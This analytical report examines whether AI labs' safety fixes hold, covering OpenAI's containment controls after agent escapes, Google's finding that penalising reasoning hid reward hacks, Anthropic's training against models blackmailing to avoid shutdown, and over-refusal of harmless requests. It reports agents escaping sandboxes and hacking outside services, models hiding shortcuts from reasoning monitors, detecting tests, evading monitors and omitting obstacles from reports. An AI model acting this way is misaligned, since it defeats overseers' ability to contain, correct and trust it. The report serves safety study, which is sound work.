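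OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. In November the company presented Control Room, its system for halting research models. According to 日本時事新聞, the new system works whether or not a researcher's own program includes a way to stop. A halt can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because of the way the system stores permissions to run, and OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

On 18 November, OpenAI published a broader account of its controls. It said that at the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during training, so it has to depend mainly on containment and monitoring. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now pages the security team and stops the job automatically.

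### What kinds of controls OpenAI added

The table sorts the main controls by what they do. It leaves out further training of the models, which is meant to change their behaviour and doesn't fit any of these categories.

| Date | Control | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5–6 July | Blocks on known weak points in the software service | Removes a hazard, but only on routes already used |
| From 20 July | Removal of the software service from the research environment | Removes a hazard |
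| From 20 July | Stronger isolation of each job inside a virtual machine | Limits harm |
| August | Monitoring of more training and testing | Detects |
| August | Pause within 30 minutes if staff can't rule out a serious breach | Limits harm |
| August | Plan for who responds to misalignment and who can stop a job | Documents |
| 16 September | Process for disclosing incidents | Documents |
| After 20 September | Blocking of outside connections at two independent layers | Removes a hazard |
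| 28 September | Guidelines for safety documentation before training continues | Documents |
| October | Offline training environment | Removes a hazard |
| October | Repeated attacks on the barriers by OpenAI's own models | Detects |
| November | Central system that halts a model within 35 seconds | Limits harm |

Four of the twelve controls remove a hazard or try to, while between 2% and 8% of recommendations in the hospital studies were strong. The comparison is rough, because the number of controls depends on how one divides up OpenAI's changes, and OpenAI probably publicises its major changes more than its reminders to staff. Still, by Leveson's order of preference, this is a much better mix than most hospitals produced. One reason may be that OpenAI owns the whole environment and can rebuild it, whereas a hospital team usually can't redesign the building or the computer system.

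The early July blocks show why a fix's category alone doesn't determine whether it works. They were design changes, which rank above warnings and rules, but they covered so little that agents got out again within days.

Offline training also removes the hazard only until employees start using the model for their work. The model then gets many of those connections back, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk.

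### Whether OpenAI removed any controls

OpenAI has removed at least one old control, a software service that let agents install programs without contacting public sites directly. The service was meant as a safety measure, but agents turned it into their main route out. Like the cockpit lock in the Germanwings crash, it created a new danger, though OpenAI found it could do without the service.

OpenAI also disabled the hacking test that the agents had been taking, which removed a source of information as well as a danger. The test was still off at the time of the technical report, and OpenAI had not automatically allowed less risky hacking tests to resume either.

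OpenAI has also merged some of its oversight. It added its new misalignment procedure to an existing incident response plan. In August it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and release. Control Room puts the power to stop research jobs in one system.

OpenAI has not reported retiring any monitor, approval step or written rule because it was redundant. It may have done so privately, since companies rarely announce that they have switched off a safety check. But outsiders can't compare how many controls it has added and removed, so they can't tell whether redundant controls are accumulating in the pipeline. The removals it has disclosed were all responses to danger, and none came from a routine review like the one in Hale's loop for managing rules.

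### July and September compared

The best evidence for convergence is how much faster OpenAI noticed its second major escape:

| | July | September |
|---|---|---|
| Time from reaching the internet to detection | 11 days | Within 15 minutes |
| Time from reaching the internet to stopping the job | 11 or 12 days | Less than 3 hours |
| Known effect outside OpenAI | Break-in at Hugging Face and misuse of accounts at other services | Questions to a chatbot |

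These are large improvements, and wider monitoring probably explains much of the one in the first row. The smaller effect in September may be partly due to luck. That model was trying to answer a research question, so it had less reason to break into other systems than the July agents, which were trying to pass a hacking test.

The changes since September are also what one would expect from an improving pipeline. OpenAI took training offline, fixed the step that had failed in September, and began asking for an argument that all the safeguards together are adequate. Such an argument could help it avoid repeating its mistake of early July, when it repaired a service without asking whether its agents should have access to it. But the argument could also become a long document that nobody reads. One test would be whether reviewers ever stop a training run because of what they find in it.

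OpenAI fixed its containment twice and had another escape each time, which is the case against convergence. The first escape came about two days after the first fixes, and the September escape came about two months after the second round. The gaps should lengthen if the optimistic view is right, but two gaps aren't enough to estimate a trend. OpenAI also paused much of its research for part of the second gap, so its agents had fewer chances to escape.

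The September escape is partly evidence of how long good fixes take to build, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the August plan was bad. In August OpenAI was still moving research jobs to more secure environments and developing a tool to stop tests across the company, and it presented Control Room only in November. The delay is still a weakness of patching if models gain new abilities faster than engineers can finish the fixes.

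### Why the number of incidents doesn't settle it

Many of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in 2026 happened before its fixes, so the run of disclosures doesn't by itself show that its agents were getting worse. The company disclosed one breach in July, six incidents on 16 September, and several more over the next ten days. But models had uploaded files to public sites in October 2025 and January 2026, agents had begun leaving each other messages in May, and the Australian case was in June. Among the incidents with a clear date, only the escape on 20 September came after the August controls.

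OpenAI was also looking much harder for incidents. After the July breach it reviewed millions of past sessions for similar behaviour, and it now searches for cases without waiting for employees to report them.

Meanwhile, the models changed. Astra is better at hacking than any model OpenAI had released before, so a barrier that would have contained an older model might not contain this one. The formula a / (p − r) implies a higher long-run incident rate for a system that changes this quickly. The July breach also involved agents that had been trained while the message board was in use. Closing the board didn't undo whatever they had learned from it, and new training may or may not undo it.

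The biggest obstacle to a verdict is that OpenAI doesn't publish how many incidents it has per session, per hour of agent work, or per training run. It probably could, since its technical report tracks unauthorised communication between agents during one training run. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply. If OpenAI repeated that measurement on each major run, using the same definitions, outsiders could see whether the controls were working. The result also suggests that OpenAI should report serious incidents separately, because the overall rate alone would have hidden their rise.

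Until then, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its agents now cause fewer incidents for the amount of work they do. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the company got much better between July and September at noticing escapes, and has since removed an important hazard from training.

### What the fixes cost

The pauses are the most visible drawback. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A significant number of Astra jobs were still paused in mid-August because they didn't yet meet the standards. The company moved safety research to the new environments first, which should have reduced the risk of the fixes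 delaying it.

OpenAI also gave up some work it had already paid for. It stopped work on the research model behind most of the July activity and on models derived from it, and after the September escape it decided to start a new training run.

Unlike a pause, monitoring is a continuing burden. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored, though this varies a lot between jobs. If the figure stays near 20% as use grows, the burden is large but bounded, which is compatible with convergence. If each new incident leads to another monitor and the figure climbs to 30% or 40%, that would be a sign of ossification. A single published estimate can't show whether the figure is rising. The estimate also excludes the time people spend answering alerts, and OpenAI hasn't said how many alerts are false.

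OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the slowdown as a deliberate choice, saying in an interview quoted by thezvi, "I think it is a good time to slow down." He added that the company had shifted a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Fortune reports that in August OpenAI paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time. Astra's test results contributed to that pause, so the fixes that followed the Hugging Face breach account for only part of the slowdown.

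### Would basic security have been enough?

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts say basic security controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the cause was a combination of models improving faster than expected and "things internally that we can change and improve".

The July breach gives the experts considerable support. Many research jobs used the same login, nobody stopped the test after an alert in June, and the agents had access to a service that OpenAI later managed without. None of these problems required new science to fix. But the agents also found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about, and shared them with one another. Basic controls wouldn't have removed those flaws, but they could have limited how far the agents got.

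If the experts are right, OpenAI spent much of 2026 removing common faults that a careful review could have found without a breach. Patching brings the quickest improvement at that stage, so a better record in 2027 wouldn't show that patching also works against rarer and stranger failures. Even the basic work shouldn't be called easy. OpenAI had spent two months closing routes to the internet and knew exactly what it was trying to prevent, but in September a model found a route it had missed.

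## Do fixes to a model's behaviour hold beyond the case that prompted them?

Most of the controls OpenAI added in 2026 are outside its models. A company can also train a model to behave differently, which changes the model itself. Nobody can then simply look inside the model to see what it learned.

Reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of whatever scored well. Suppose a company penalises the charting agent whenever a grader detects it uploading a customer file. The agent might learn to protect customers' data, or it might learn to avoid one website or to leave the upload out of its report, much as miners ticked the boxes on hazard cards without making the job safer. Any of these would end the penalties, so the company can't tell from a better score which one the agent learned.

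### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks, or shortcuts, to a model's written reasoning, which developers often monitor.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small training run. As the run went on, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The run didn't contribute to any released model, so these figures don't describe Argon itself.

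Google also measured the share of reward hacks in which the model took the shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning. This share rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. It is a share of the hacks, not of all tasks, so it doesn't show how often the model cheated.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning became. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, given the 26% increase, 126 in the same number of tasks at the end. It would have left 11 of the first 100 and 46 of the later 126 out of its reasoning. Someone who relied on that reasoning would have found 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, an apparent improvement of 10%. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have reported a 61% improvement. In the formula for recorded incidents, the penalty lowered the share detected while the true rate rose.

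Google compared this with a similar run after it had hidden the model's thoughts. In that run, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. This is only one comparison, and the 26% figure is based on signs of hacking, not confirmed cases. Still, the result supports Google's policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

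*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a project that used reinforcement learning to discourage models from scheming, or secretly working against their developers. The trainers also took the precaution of rewarding only the model's actions, without looking at its reasoning at that stage. However, they had already put some pressure on the reasoning by training the model on written examples.

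Even a penalty on the final answer can affect the reasoning. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models in simple artificial environments for mentioning in their answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers suspect the same would happen in more realistic settings but haven't shown it.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if developers avoid these mistakes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more attention to methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

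### Teaching the answer or the reasons

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on how far a training fix generalises. In 2025 its researchers put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this in Claude.

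They first looked for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. The tests gave the model tools and let it act alone, so the training hadn't covered anything like them. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved like an AI in science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. In Leveson's terms, the false assumption was that good behaviour in conversation would carry over to an agent with tools.

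The researchers then compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the results. The amounts are in tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes:

| Added training | Amount | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
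| Similar examples, with more discussion of ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 examples of an AI doing the right thing in situations very like the tests, and it barely helped. For the next set, the researchers told the model writing the examples to think carefully about ethics, then removed those instructions before training. The AI in these examples still did the right thing, but put more effort into explaining why. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%.

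In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. For instance, the user might be able to reach a reasonable goal by getting round some form of oversight. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it by referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%, so advice on the right subject did little good unless it was also well reasoned.

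The large set of similar examples and the much smaller set of advice look equally good on these three tests. A difference appeared only in a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on a test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much elsewhere.

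Anthropic had already used such training on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which learned from artificial dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, another FAR.AI talk, says that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it had realised it was being tested. A model that has seen thousands of artificial dilemmas may get good at recognising them. This is a guess, but it would explain both results.

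Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model directly on documents about the constitution, along with stories in which AIs behave well. None of this material targeted the tests, and many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of learning about the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

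The rate was still 19%, though the researchers expect more documents to lower it further. They also found that the model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. This difference persisted even in Opus 4.5, so a model can learn to describe its developer's values without fully adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop reward hacking in a training environment that encourages it.

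### When known faults turn up in new places

Much still needed fixing later in 2026. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company had set up the test environment incorrectly, which gave the models an internet connection. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its own tests. In both cases, the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking.

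Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Before the incidents, Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it published with earlier models.

The incidents show that a model can have a very low blackmail rate and still lack restraint in a hacking exercise. Anthropic had adopted the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* by then, but it may not have had a training fix for these faults, so the incidents don't prove that one failed.

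In the December update, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiments on advice and stories, because Lindsey is describing what usually happens, while the experiments compared a few promising methods on older models. Lindsey also works at the company that developed those methods, which has no obvious reason to understate their success.

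AI may soon make training fixes much easier to develop. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models to do better on public benchmarks. For all ten, it found fixes that raised scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable.

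That could help a company respond to incidents quickly. But training a model on cases that resemble a test also raises its score on that test, so success on the target benchmarks can't show how well the fixes work in other cases. A company that uses AI to write its training patches should keep some tests hidden from that AI. If the charting agent improves on the privacy tests the AI could see but not on the hidden ones, the company has probably only taught it to pass those tests.

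### GPT-6.2 and the problems it leaves out

A fix can also reduce one kind of misbehaviour while another gets worse. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

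Similarly, the charting agent might learn not to upload the customer file, but then deliver incomplete charts without mentioning that the file wouldn't open. No data would leak, but the company might make a decision based on them. Someone who measured only forbidden actions would conclude that the agent had improved.

OpenAI responded by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced the omissions, so written rules can work. But the instructions don't change the model itself, so anyone who uses it without them would presumably still get the omissions. The effect would also be worth measuring late in long jobs, when OpenAI's earlier models tended to lose track of instructions.

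The test results have become harder to interpret. According to passages quoted by thezvi, the document OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model had detected that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Some of the improvement in its workplace behaviour may therefore appear only in tests, although these findings don't establish that.

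### Specific rules or explained principles

In its constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic generally prefers teaching a model good values and judgement to giving it strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate. But a rule can't anticipate every situation, and following it rigidly may defeat its purpose.

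The constitution also suggests that a model can learn a broader lesson from a narrow rule than the rule's writers intended. If Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping. Anthropic still keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, because it considers the harm from a mistake too great to rely on Claude's judgement.

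OpenAI's Model Spec, its equivalent document, gives more weight to an explicit structure. It sets broad goals, notes that they can conflict, and settles many of these conflicts through a "chain of command". Nobody can override the rules at the top. Below them, a developer's instructions normally take priority over a user's, and either can override many default behaviours. This lets developers predict which instruction the model will follow.

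The documents differ less than this contrast suggests. OpenAI also asks its models to consider the intention behind an instruction, and Anthropic also ranks the people Claude should listen to. Under either document, the charting agent probably shouldn't upload the file. OpenAI's main reason would be that the company had told the agent to keep files on the local machine. Anthropic would also want the agent to understand the harm to the customers, and that understanding might stop it even if the company had forgotten to give the instruction.

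Anthropic's experiments support explaining things to a model, but they don't settle whether principles are better than rules, because the successful examples gave reasons and a rule can come with reasons too. A company could tell its agent, "Never put customer records on a public site, because the customers haven't agreed to it and nobody can take back a copy." A monitor could still check this rule, and the reason might help the agent see that it shouldn't paste the same records into an outside chatbot. *Model Spec Midtraining*, another Anthropic study, also supports explanation. According to Anthropic's summary, it found that models generalise better from later alignment training if they first learn to understand the document that describes their intended behaviour.

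A patch that teaches a principle is harder to check than one that teaches a rule. Engineers can test a rule against uploading customer records by counting how often the agent uploads one. To judge whether the agent "respects privacy", they have to test it in many different situations, with some agreement about the right answer in each. A company that relies on principles therefore needs better tests than one that relies on rules, especially for situations that its training examples didn't cover.

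### Refusals of harmless requests

Some fixes apply too broadly. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that share a few words with them. These refusals are the clearest sign that a company has constrained its model too much. Users notice them immediately, but few companies publish refusal rates for harmless requests that outsiders can compare over time.

The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects users' complaints from August 2026 that an update had made Google's Gemini app refuse ordinary creative writing. One user said the app had treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's average rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars in the reviews that followed.

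This is weak evidence. The site is anonymous and exists to document AI's failings, and angry users are more likely to leave reviews. Star ratings also don't measure what share of harmless requests the app refused. According to a separate test report cited in the article, the filters blocked harmless work and still let explicit images through. But the report appeared on 9 August, more than two weeks before the update, so it can't show what the update did.

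Anthropic has published better measurements for the filters it uses to stop Claude from helping with weapons and similar dangers. An early prototype was hard to trick but refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points on a sample of real use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later design, which also needed far less computing power.

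For a million requests, those rates come to about 3,800 extra refusals in the first case and 500 refusals in the second. The comparison is approximate because one figure is an increase and the other is a total, and some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. Still, the filters became less burdensome as engineers worked on them. They are separate from the model and cover a few narrow subjects, so Anthropic could adjust them without retraining Claude. A model that has become too cautious in general would be harder to correct.

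Refusal rates are most informative when a company publishes them alongside its results on dangerous requests, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. After each patch, the company could test pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless. For the charting agent, the harmful request might be to post a customer file on a public site, and the harmless one to post a chart the company had approved for publication. If the agent refuses both, it has learned to avoid uploads without learning which ones do harm.
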